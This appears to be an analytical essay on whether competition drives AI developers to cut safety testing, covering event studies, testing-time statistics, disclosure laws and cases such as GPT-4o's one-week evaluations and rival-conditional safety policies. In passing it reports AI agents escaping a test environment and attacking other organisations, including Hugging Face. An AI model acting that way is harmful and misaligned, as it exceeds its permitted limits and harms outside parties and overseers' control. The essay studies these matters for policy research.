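Investors try to anticipate years of profit, so their reactions to a developer's launch might reveal harm to its rivals that doesn't yet appear in sales. Economists look for such reactions with an *event study*, which here would compare how a rival's share price moves shortly before and after the launch with how it moves at other times.

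An AI developer's value depends roughly on the size of the AI market multiplied by the developer's share. Suppose one developer's launch persuades investors that the market will be 5% larger than they thought, but that a rival's share will be 39% instead of 40%. The rival's value rises by about 2.4%, and someone who looked only at its share price would think the launch had helped it. To estimate the loss from the smaller share, a researcher needs to compare the rival with a company that profits from the whole market whoever wins, such as a chip maker that supplies every developer. If the chip maker's value rises by 5%, the gap of about 2.6 percentage points is an estimate of what the rival lost.

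OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that matter most for this test, had no publicly traded shares during their launches from 2023 to mid-2026. Google's parent company is publicly traded, but most of its revenue comes from advertising, and it owns part of Anthropic, so a successful Claude launch could raise its share price even while Gemini lost customers. Investors also learn about many launches in advance, so the price may move days earlier. Anthropic has applied to list its shares on the Nasdaq. Nearly all of its revenue comes from AI, so its share price on the day of an unexpected OpenAI launch would be a much cleaner measure.

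Published event studies of model releases haven't tested whether developers gain at each other's expense. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examines interest rates on US government bonds around 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025. Long-term rates fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. Bond rates reflect what investors expect of the whole economy, so they can't show whether Google loses when OpenAI releases a model. Björkegren also found hints that American technology shares did worse around open releases than around closed ones. That would make sense if free models take revenue from companies that sell AI, but he considers the result too noisy to rely on.

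Borri and colleagues measured how closely each company's share price follows growth in AI use. Over the five days around a frontier developer's release, companies whose shares follow it most closely outperformed those whose shares follow it least by 1.7%, or 0.9% after adjusting for other known influences on share prices. The first group includes many retailers and other companies that build no AI models. The result suggests that investors expect better AI to help some parts of the economy more than others, but it doesn't distinguish the effect on the developer from the effect on its rivals.

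### How much is a short lead worth?

A model typically leads Epoch's index for only about seven weeks, but companies have held the lead for longer because OpenAI often replaced its own model at the top. The lead passed between companies at most five times from September 2024 to June 2026, so a company held it for at least three and a half months on average.

A seven-week lead can still be worth a lot of money. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If having the best model raised that by a hypothetical 10%, each week in the lead would be worth about $130 million. An extra week of safety testing would cost that much if the next rival's launch date were fixed. But a sole supplier would also lose that much by waiting a week if the better model led its own customers to use it 10% more. The $130 million is a reason to race only to the extent that it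 is revenue taken from rivals.

Having the top-ranked model also matters more to some customers than to others. ChatGPT kept more than three-quarters of the app market while other companies' models ranked first on the index at various times, and Cohen and colleagues expect saved conversations and habit to keep many users from switching. Programmers who use OpenRouter have fewer reasons to stay with one company's models.

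The first developer to automate AI research may win a prize that these sales figures don't measure. A developer could lose no customers to its rivals today and still fear that one of them will soon improve its models too quickly for anyone to catch up. Gan models a contest for this kind of prize, and Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement suggests the same fear. According to Yeni Safak, Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals.

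Short leads are some evidence that better AI does not yet give its owner a large advantage in building the next model. If it did, leads should be getting longer, but Epoch finds that open models trail closed ones by only about four months. Arbel and Tokson think discoveries spread too fast for anyone to stay ahead, which would explain the short leads. But Epoch's measures cover released models, and a developer that automated its research would probably do so first with an unreleased model.

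Even if there is no prize for coming first, a developer could still race because it fears coming second. Arbel and Tokson accept that belief in a race is enough to change behaviour.

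## How could one test whether rival launches cause safety cuts?

Grey and Segerie write that when a competitor announces a breakthrough, other developers feel pressure to respond with their own releases, "often cutting short planned safety evaluations". Researchers could check this because it concerns the timing of particular decisions. They would need a *discriminating observation*, meaning one clearly more probable under one explanation than under the other.

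| Observation | If rivals cause the haste | If technical opportunity causes it | Does it discriminate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers release models more often | Expected | Expected | No |
| Spending on chips and research rises | Expected | Expected | No |
| Developers cut safety work around rivals' launches | Cuts bunch around launches and leaks | Cuts fall on any date | Yes, if the bunching exceeds chance |
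| Developers that are behind cut more than those ahead | Likely, though in some models laggards give up | Possible, since laggards can copy proven methods | Weakly |
| A developer's safety rules loosen if a rival goes ahead | Expected | Unlikely | Yes, for managers' motives, less so for their actions |
| A rival stops or slows down | Others may slow down too | Others carry on | Yes if they slow down, hardly if they carry on |

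If other developers slow down when one pauses, they were probably rushing because of rivalry, since the pause does not change what their own research can achieve. If they don't slow down, they may be indifferent to rivals, or they may still be racing just as hard, like the developers in Gan's model.

A safety rule that lapses if a competitor releases a similar model without safeguards is good evidence that managers had competitors in mind when they wrote it. But they may never use that exception, and a company that wanted looser rules anyway might cite competitors as an excuse.

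A difference between leading and trailing companies is harder to interpret. In Fernández Domingos and Han's online game, the danger from an unsafe move fell only on the player who made it. Much of the harm from an unsafe AI model would fall on other people, so a company that is behind may have less reason for restraint than those players had.

Pauses and rule changes are rare, but developers launch dozens of models a year, so the timing of safety cuts relative to rival launches is the best candidate for a statistical test.

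### Measuring the safety work behind a release

Researchers could adapt the event study, which economists use on share prices, to safety testing. Each observation would be one release of one model, and the study would compare releases that coincided with a rival's launch with similar releases that did not. It could start from GovAI's list of 375 releases. GovAI's researchers have already shown that outsiders can use public sources to judge why a launch was late.

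The most direct measure of safety work is the number of working days that outside testers had with the model before launch. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that testers had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They add that testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious faults, because they usually lack time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations.

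The kind of access matters as well as the number of days. Testers who can only send the model questions learn less in a day than testers who can also inspect its internal workings or retrain it. A study that counted only days would miss the cut if a developer kept the week of testing but withdrew the deeper access.

Researchers could also record how many planned evaluations the developer completed and how many days after launch it published its safety report. The delay is now a less useful measure because California requires large developers to publish a report by launch day. A rarer but stronger sign is a *waiver*, a decision by managers to skip or relax a test that the company's own rules require.

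These measures capture effort and disclosure, not how safe the finished model is. *Racing to Release* (2026), which applies Hill and Stein's approach to freely downloadable language models on the website Hugging Face, has the same gap. It finds that the attention a model receives may depend as much on when it comes out as on its potential. This is evidence that developers gain from good timing, but the study doesn't measure safety, so it can't establish whether hurried models were more dangerous.

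A researcher with four measures and two definitions of "near a rival's launch" can run eight tests. Even if rivals had no effect, at least one of the eight would look significant about 34% of the time at the usual 5% threshold, assuming the tests are independent. Researchers should therefore choose one main measure before they see the data.

### Which rival launches count

The study should treat the moment when the developer's managers learned of the rival's plans as the event. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a company's new capabilities become visible to its rival only after a delay. The rival's launch day is therefore usually the first day on which its plans could affect the developer's decisions. If a credible leak came earlier, the study should use the date of the leak.

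Borri and colleagues compiled a calendar of 65 model launches, 29 of them by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They looked for share-price reactions within a few days of each launch. A safety team with four weeks of planned tests could react to a rival's launch at any time in those weeks, so a study of safety cuts could check whether a rival launched during the planned testing period.

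A study comparing releases with and without a rival launch during testing should count only launches that directly threaten the model under test, for example because they offer the same customers something at least as good. If it counted every launch, and launches came at random once every 14 days on average, about 86% of four-week testing periods would contain at least one, leaving too few releases without one for comparison. If directly threatening launches came at random every 60 days on average, about 37% of those periods would contain at least one.

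The appendix to the protein study by Hill and Stein gives a formula for how strongly a rival should matter. In their model, a scientist keeps improving a project until the proportional gain from one more day, Q′(m)/Q(m), falls to

r + g(1 − s) / (Δ(2 − g(1 − s)))

Here r is the daily loss from delay, g is the probability that a rival is working on the same project, and s is the runner-up's reward as a share of the winner's. The rival may have started up to Δ days earlier or later. Without a rival, g is zero and only r remains. In this model, someone who cared about the result but not about who finished first would also work until the gain fell to r, so removing the rival would lead to the same testing time as imposing a common rule.

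In the earlier invented example, delay cost 1% a day and a developer without rivals tested for 36 days. If the runner-up earns half as much as the winner and Δ is 30 days, the formula gives about 30 days of testing when there is an even chance of a rival, and about 24 when a rival is certain. A leak that turned an even chance into a certainty would therefore shorten testing by five or six days. If the runner-up earned nothing, a certain rival would reduce testing to about 15 days.

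If rival launches cause safety cuts, the cuts should be largest when the leak about the launch is credible, the rival is close behind and second place is worth little. If researchers found the same cut after every rival launch, however distant the rival, they should suspect another cause.

The comparison releases should come from the same developer, in the same year if possible, and bring similar improvements. Even then, a developer that fears its rivals all year may hurry every release equally, and the event study would find no difference although the developer was racing throughout. The study can detect only the extra haste caused by a rival's launch close to the release date.

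### How often would a cut coincide with a launch by chance?

Suppose rival launches come at random, on average once every 14 days. A given date then has a 63% chance (1 − e^(−14/14)) of falling within a week of a launch, before or after, and a 25% chance (1 − e^(−4/14)) of falling within two days of one. If the launches came exactly 14 days apart, every date would be within a week of one.

Suppose someone thinks a developer is equally likely to cut tests because of rivals or for unrelated reasons. They expect 80% of cuts caused by rivals to fall within a week of a rival's launch, compared with 63% of other cuts. If the developer makes one cut and it falls in that window, the probability that rivals caused it rises to only 0.80/(0.80 + 0.63), or 56%. If they instead expect 60% of cuts caused by rivals to fall within two days of a launch, compared with 25% of other cuts, one cut in that narrower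 window raises the probability to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.25), or 71%.

A single coincidence is therefore weak evidence, even when the dates are close. Several cuts would be stronger evidence, but even if the developer is racing, some of its cuts will fall outside the window and count against the theory. On the figures above, raising the probability of racing from 50% to 95% would take about 11 cuts on average with the two-day window and about 44 with the one-week window.

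The narrower window helps only if researchers know when managers decided to make the cut. Managers may decide to skip a test weeks before the launch, and outsiders usually see only the launch. Coincidences in timing also become less informative as launches become more frequent. Segreto's average for the first half of 2026 is one launch every eight days, and at that rate a random date has a 39% chance of falling within two days of a launch. One cut in that window would then raise the probability only to about 60%.

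Companies prefer to launch in the middle of the week and avoid holidays, so launch dates are not quite random. Researchers can allow for this by moving each safety cut to many random dates in the same season, on the same day of the week, and counting how often it still falls near a rival's launch.

### How many releases would the study need?

Suppose a study compares 20 releases near a rival's launch with 20 others, and testing times within each group have a standard deviation of 20 days. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 20 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or 6.3 days. The study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level if the true difference is about 2.8 times the standard error, or about 18 days.

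A developer that gives outside testers one week can't cut that time by 18 days, so this study could never reliably detect a cut there. Cuts of five or six days, like those in the invented example, would also be too small to detect reliably. Detecting a five-day difference would require about 250 releases in each group. At the 2026 rates in Segreto's data, OpenAI and Anthropic together produce about 23 flagship releases a year, so the study would need about 22 years of releases.

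Small studies can also miss changes in rare outcomes. If managers normally waive a required test in 10% of releases, a study with 20 releases in each group would reliably detect an increase only if the rate near rival launches rose to about 50%.

Better records would help more than a larger sample of models. Much of the variation in testing time comes from differences between models, which a developer already allows for in its test schedule. If researchers had that schedule, they could measure how far the actual testing fell short of the plan. If that shortfall had a standard deviation of 6 days, twenty releases in each group would be enough to detect a difference of about 5 days. This method would miss cuts if a developer planned less testing from the start, so researchers would also have to check whether the plans were getting shorter.

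### Other explanations for a cut near a rival's launch

A new training method can lead several companies to finish models at about the same time and give each a reason to launch quickly, even without rivalry. Researchers can get around this by studying launches near rival events whose dates were set long in advance. Google, for example, announces the date of its annual I/O conference months ahead, so the date doesn't depend on what its engineers discover that spring. If OpenAI and Anthropic regularly tested less before launches timed to precede I/O, a shared discovery would be a poor explanation. This test has few cases, because Google has held only four of these conferences since GPT-4 came out. They also always take place in May, so anything else that happens every May could confuse the result.

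A second check is to compare safety testing with other launch work, such as translating the app or testing its billing system. If the time spent on all of it falls equally, the company may be rushing everything because of a rival, or it may have better tools. If only safety testing shrinks, tools that speed up all kinds of work are a less likely explanation.

Managers who expect a new Gemini model in May may shorten their tests in April. A study that dates the event to Google's launch day would count those shortened tests as ordinary behaviour. Dating the event to the first credible leak reduces this error, and researchers can also compare expected launches with surprise ones. They should analyse the weeks just before each event separately, because a cut in that period may be a reaction to what managers already knew.

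A safety cut can also cause a rival launch. If Anthropic cuts its tests for its own reasons and launches early, OpenAI may respond by launching two days later. The launch dates would look the same if OpenAI's plans had prompted the cut. Researchers should therefore count only rival events that managers knew about before they decided on the cut.

Automated tests may find just as many faults in fewer days. Counting completed evaluations as well as days would identify some of these cases, but it would be better for independent testers to score every model on the same safety tests, as the protein archive scores structures. If the models with short testing periods do no worse than the others, their testing was probably not weaker.

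A minor update needs less testing than a new flagship, and developers may rush out minor updates just after a rival's launch. Researchers should therefore compare updates of similar size, though Epoch's scores are imprecise and give only a rough guide. The EU's code lets a company release a "similarly safe or safer" model without outside evaluation if it resembles an earlier model that the company has already judged safe. Managers in a hurry may be tempted to put a larger update in this category, so researchers should also check whether developers use the exemption more often just after a rival's launch.

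Missing data could hide safety cuts, because developers that cut their testing have the most reason not to disclose it. Suppose developers disclose how long testers had for all 20 comparison releases, and the average is 10 days. They disclose it for only 15 of the 20 releases near rival launches, and that average is also 10 days. If testers had no time at all for the other five, the true average near rival launches is 7.5 days. Researchers should report the result both for the disclosed cases alone and under the worst plausible assumption about the undisclosed ones. They should also test whether developers disclose less when a rival has just launched.

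### Which records would developers have to disclose?

For each release, researchers would need the original and final test schedules, the number of days and type of access outside testers had, and the evaluations planned and completed. They would also need any waivers, with dates, and the date managers first heard of the rival's plans. Dates are more useful than stated reasons because managers who know that outsiders will read their records may stop citing a rival as the reason for a change.

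The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) and the EU code cover some of these records.

| Record | California law | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Original and final test schedules | No | Time allowed for testing, in a report to the regulator |
| Outside testers' days and access | Only the "extent" of their involvement | Yes, in a report to the regulator |
| Evaluations planned and completed | Public summary of risk assessments and their results | Detailed results, in a report to the regulator |
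| Waivers and their reasons | Only material changes to the company's published rules, with a justification | Breaches of the company's own rules, in a review at least once a year |
| Date when managers heard of a rival's plans | No | No |

Under the California law, a company that changes its safety rules has 30 days to publish the change. If rivals launch at random, once every 14 days on average, there is an 88% chance of at least one launch in those 30 days. An outsider who knows only the publication date can't tell whether a rival launched before or after managers made the change.

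The EU code provides much more detail, but only about companies that sign it, and their reports go to the EU's AI Office in confidence. The companies need to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office could run a version of the event study itself, because signatories must describe how they decided to go ahead with a model and keep track of key safety decisions, which they must produce on request. A company may send its full report up to 15 working days after launch if the AI Office accepts that it is acting in good faith, so a late report doesn't always mean that the company neglected its duties.

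Illinois is the only American state that requires independent audits, while California and New York do not, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The annual audits start in 2028, and the auditor must get all reasonably necessary materials unredacted, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. An auditor could therefore see test schedules and waivers. The public would see a summary and a redacted report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

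The audit's purpose limits its value for this study. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as a check that the developer complied with the act and has internal controls to ensure compliance. Suppose a company shortened the testing period in its own rules two days after a rival's launch and then followed the shorter rule. It could pass the audit without anyone having to ask why the rule changed. But according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), companies must keep each unredacted audit report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so the records would survive for later research.

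California has since passed two laws regulating AI auditors, but the laws do not require audits. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that the laws, signed in September 2026, will require auditors to register and keep their reports for at least ten years. An executive order issued days later raised the possibility of placing government-approved verifiers inside frontier AI companies.

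Evaluators working inside a company are the most promising source of the missing dates. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes arrangements that give outsiders roughly the same access as employees to staff, internal systems and documents. Two early assessments were small. One person from METR, which tests AI models, spent three weeks examining part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

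Neither team's job was to find out why managers chose a launch date. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend starting with the monitoring, security and alignment of AI that companies use internally, and suggest that evaluators might later check whether companies keep promises to slow down. An evaluator with continuous access could compare the testing planned before a rival's launch with the testing done afterwards, but only if the company agreed that release decisions were part of the evaluator's job.

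Federal law would not supply the records either. Saxena reported in mid-September that none of 11 AI bills that had cleared committee, including one that would require outside audits, had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would place outside evaluators inside the companies (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). A draft bill from Anthropic would require registered evaluators to review each developer regularly (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). In November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) judged the scope and timing of any new laws uncertain because different parties would control Congress and the White House.

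Congress could also demand documents without passing a law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats, who won both chambers in November's elections, are promising to investigate technology companies, and that one senator spoke of issuing many subpoenas. Congress could use subpoenas to obtain launch calendars and internal messages that neither the California law nor the EU code covers. But committees would probably ask about releases that already look suspicious, and the event study also needs the same records for releases that nobody suspects.

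## What do known safety cuts and rule changes show about rivals' influence?

Outsiders lack the records for a full event study, but journalists have described several cases in which a developer hurried or changed its plans, and two developers have added provisions about rivals to their safety rules. Most of the accounts concern OpenAI. It may hurry more than other companies, or it may have more employees who talk to reporters, so we can't tell from these cases how common such episodes are.

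The same four questions apply to every case. Did a rival's move come first? Did the developer change its plan afterwards? Did it drop safety work, or do the same work faster? Would it have launched on the same date anyway? A case can be informative even if only one or two of these can be answered, but showing that a rival caused a safety cut requires answers to all four.

### GPT-4o and the eve of Google's conference

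OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its annual I/O conference. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the model's evaluations for catastrophic risk into a single week, despite complaints from employees. Three people told the newspaper that members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry because OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." Before the testing began, the company had already invited staff to a launch party.

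OpenAI disputed the criticism of its testing but did not dispute that it had hurried. Spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had held back some audio and visual features to continue safety work on them. A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, said one week had been enough to complete the evaluations, though he admitted the timing was "squeezed".

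His team had anticipated the problem. In April he and the company's leaders agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held rehearsals a few weeks before the launch and booked evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so they could start as soon as the model was ready.

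On this account, OpenAI completed all its tests, but faster and with less time for review. The team warned the Safety Advisory Group, which advises OpenAI's leaders on whether a model needs more safeguards, that the group would have little time to analyse the results. OpenAI published its safety report, the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), on 8 August, 87 days after the launch.

The fallback plan suggests that OpenAI cared more about the launch date than about launching the newest version. Because testing comes last, testers lose time when a company fixes a date and the model arrives late, whether the company chose the date to upstage a competitor or to suit its marketing department. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, said he had already noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet shipping dates. His remark suggests that such haste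 was not limited to GPT-4o and the week of Google's conference.

The Post did not mention Google's conference, but it is a plausible reason for the date, since OpenAI's leaders knew when it would be held. A weekday picked at random from April, May and June would have had about a 1 in 65 chance of falling on the eve of the conference. But people remember this launch partly because of the coincidence, and they forget the many launches that coincided with nothing. Even if the conference explains the day, the Post's account doesn't show whether OpenAI would otherwise have launched a week later, giving the testers two weeks instead of one, or a week earlier.

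### Months of testing cut to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper had spoken to eight people, including OpenAI staff and outside testers (*OpenAI used to test its AI models for months*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that evaluators sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that some researchers thought OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as the creation of biological weapons. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that testing had also become less thorough and had fewer resources.

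If these people are right, OpenAI did less safety work on each model, rather than the same work in fewer days. The evidence that rivals influenced the cuts is much weaker. City AM wrote that the shorter tests came "as OpenAI races to stay ahead of competitors", and Investing.com used similar words. Both mention the race and the cuts together, but neither names a rival launch that came first or a decision that followed it. The cuts also happened over about two years, while AI development changed in many other ways.

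Asked about the Financial Times article, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the Preparedness Framework, which the company had updated on 15 April. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its evaluations had to keep up. The company had therefore built a growing set of automated tests, and its experts still carried out "deep dives". This explanation rests on technical opportunity, so it would apply equally to a developer without rivals.

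More frequent releases can explain only part of the change. In Segreto's data, OpenAI released a flagship model about every 52 days in 2025, or about seven a year. One week of testing for each would total 49 days a year, compared with about 180 days for GPT-4 alone.

Tests would have to have improved enormously to account for the rest. In the earlier model of how long a developer should test, if GPT-4's testers found 1% of the remaining faults each day, six months is the best testing time when each day of delay reduces the launch's value by about 0.2%. For one week to be best with the same daily loss, testers would have to find faults almost 90 times as fast. If the tests had not improved at all, each day of delay would have to reduce the launch's value by about 14%. Both are hard to believe, so several things probably changed together, including the size of each upgrade. Rivals may have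 contributed to the loss from delay, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

A later episode shows how a release date can override safety concerns even if managers never mention a rival. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed top executives about weak security months before OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked other organisations. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. A monopolist could also cite a release date, and OpenAI's date may have come from fear of Anthropic, a promise to investors or an ordinary product plan.

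### OpenAI's "code red"

OpenAI's reaction to Google's Gemini 3 is much better evidence that a rival influenced the company. Google released the model on 18 November 2025. In a memo on 1 December, Altman told staff he was declaring a "code red" to improve ChatGPT (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). He added that OpenAI would release a reasoning model the following week that beat Gemini 3 in internal evaluations. He had already warned employees to expect "rough vibes" because of Google's recovery.

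Jacobs's *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT* summarises a report by The Wall Street Journal, which saw Altman's memo. Altman raised ChatGPT from orange to red, OpenAI's highest level of urgency. He postponed work on advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. He also encouraged staff to transfer temporarily to ChatGPT and set up a daily call for those responsible for improving it. None of the postponed projects was safety work, although the transfers might have drawn people from safety teams.

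OpenAI clearly changed its plans after a rival's move. But moving people from advertising to ChatGPT is not necessarily racing, because OpenAI sped up one product by slowing down others. The memo would count as racing if it also hurried the release of a model.

GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1, which had come out 97 days after GPT-5. Before the launch, 9to5Mac relayed a report by Tom Warren of The Verge that OpenAI had moved the release from later in December to the 9th under pressure from competitors.

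Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, 2025). Max Schwarzer, who led the team for the later stages of training, said that OpenAI had discussed that specific week many months earlier, according to VentureBeat. Simo also denied that the company had rushed the model, and said that it develops several versions at once (Axios, *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*, 2025).

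OpenAI did not build GPT-5.2 in reply to Gemini 3. Kahn reports that selected customers had been trying it for "several weeks", so OpenAI had a working version before the code red and perhaps before Gemini 3 appeared. Warren and Schwarzer may both be right about the launch date, since a company can discuss one week in the summer, settle on a later one in the autumn and return to the first when a competitor does well. If Warren is right, pressure from competitors brought the launch forward by 20 days at most, and probably by less than two weeks, since companies avoid launching over Christmas.

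Even a few days would matter if OpenAI had planned to use them for safety testing, but nobody has reported that it had. TechCrunch wrote in *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* that some employees reportedly asked for a later release so that the company could improve the model. Their request shows that some staff thought the date was too early, but not that they thought the model was unsafe.

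Simo said that GPT-5.2 was safer than earlier models on "pretty much every dimension", including how it handles conversations about self-harm. A model can behave better and still have had less testing, so her claim doesn't answer the question either. At least one safety measure did delay a product during the code red. Axios also reports that OpenAI postponed its "adult mode", promised for December, until early 2026 because it was still working on telling teenagers from adults.

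Goldman's article includes a rare remark by a chief executive about what his company would have done without a rival's launch. Google declared a code red of its own after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Sundar Pichai said in 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", because the product still had many problems. Google released the chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. It is unclear when Pichai's "few months" begin, so ChatGPT may have sped up Google's launch a great deal or hardly at all.

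### A rumour about a mathematics problem

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an internal model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous and very hard questions in mathematics. OpenAI had begun the experiment after seeing rumours online that Anthropic had already solved one, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times published as *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. People inside OpenAI saw the result as a victory in a commercial race. The article gives no source for the detail about the rumours.

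If the account is accurate, OpenAI changed its plan after forming a belief about a rival. Mathematics is also close to a pure case of relative reward, since the second person to prove a theorem gets little credit.

But the rumour also suggested that current models could solve such a problem, much as o1 had shown in 2024 that reasoning models worked. A researcher with no wish to beat Anthropic might have tried the same experiment after hearing it. A rumour about a university team would have given OpenAI the same technical information with much less commercial threat, so OpenAI's reaction to one would help separate competitive from technical motives.

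The Journal does not link the experiment to any cut in safety work. The experiment was internal and needed no launch date, so no team had to finish its pre-release tests early for it. Without the rumour, OpenAI might have run it weeks or months later, but the delay alone would not have made the model safer.

The article also describes what looks like matching. In June 2026, three days after filing confidential papers for its share sale, Anthropic announced that it was on a path towards recursive self-improvement. Less than a week later, OpenAI published a post about building an automated AI researcher and said the same day that it had filed too. One company may have been responding to the other. But both were also about to approach the same investors with similar technology, which could explain both announcements.

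### Rules that depend on what rivals do

Dates and leaks leave outsiders to infer what managers were thinking. In two documents, the managers wrote down how rivals affect their safety decisions.

OpenAI wrote in its updated framework of April 2025 that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the other developer's. The Decoder summarised the condition on severe harm as a requirement that overall risk does not increase, which is stricter than OpenAI's wording. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism.

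Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. In February 2026, Anthropic changed its rules. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors", the company no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

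GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* sets out two of Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy. The first is that if Anthropic slowed down to put safeguards in place and others did not, it would fall behind, less responsible companies could take the lead, and it would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". The second has little to do with rivals. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. This gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it, and a monopolist with the same policy would have the same incentive.

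Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic had nonetheless given the impression that it would pause alone. If he is right, Anthropic made an old condition more prominent, and no rival launch in early 2026 provoked the change. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February, 19 days before the new policy took effect, but that is probably too little time to rewrite such a policy from scratch. The appendix on competitors was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) in July.

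### Why a written condition is better evidence than a date

A rival that releases a dangerous model without safeguards does not make OpenAI's research more productive or increase its revenue per chip. Technical opportunity therefore gives OpenAI no reason to relax its own safeguards in response. The clause describes what OpenAI might do differently if only the rival's conduct changed, which is the comparison in the definition of racing.

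Managers also write such clauses in advance, so a coincidence of dates can't explain them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of developers whose safety decisions depend on rivals would write a clause like these, and that 10% of other developers would write one to keep their options open. Finding one clause would then raise the probability that rivals influence a developer's safety decisions from 50% to 86%. With the earlier figures, one safety cut within two days of a rival's launch raised it only to 71%.

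A rival can also affect a developer's safeguards without making it afraid of losing. Imagine that OpenAI's safeguards would stop 90 of every 100 attempts to misuse its model. If an equally capable model without safeguards were available elsewhere, most of those attempts would move to that model, and OpenAI's safeguards might stop only five. A developer that did not care who was ahead might then relax its safeguards, because they would do less good for the same burden. OpenAI's conditions about the overall level of risk fit this reasoning. Relaxing safeguards for this reason still meets the definition of racing, since the developer does less because of a rival, but the remedy would be safeguards on the rival's model, as a pact to slow down would not help much.

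Anthropic's condition concerns who is ahead, so it is closer to the usual idea of a race. It resembles the result of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, in which the leading team can be only as cautious as its lead allows. On Epoch's index, a company has recently kept the lead for about three and a half months on average. If Anthropic's condition requires a longer lead than that, its promise to pause may seldom apply. But Anthropic judges its own position, and it may count models that it has not released.

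In its new policy, Anthropic makes recommendations for the whole industry and separately sets out what it will do itself. The difference between the two lists is roughly the extra safety work Anthropic says it would accept under a rule that applied to everyone. The difference may overstate what Anthropic would really do, because a company can recommend measures to others more freely than it would accept them itself.

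Neither document shows that a company did less safety work. OpenAI may never use its clause, and it has promised to announce any adjustment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet the new California and EU rules, still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

Anthropic's change has a more immediate effect because it removes a promise to pause that may otherwise have applied. But that promise matters only when safeguards fall short. To show that rivals led Anthropic to reduce safety, a researcher would have to find a model that failed the 2025 policy's standard and that Anthropic trained or released anyway because it had no lead over rivals. The 2026 policy also includes a public roadmap for safety work and provides for risk reports and outside reviews. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two of the roadmap's goals, including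 a study of how changes to its data-retention rules could improve its safeguards.

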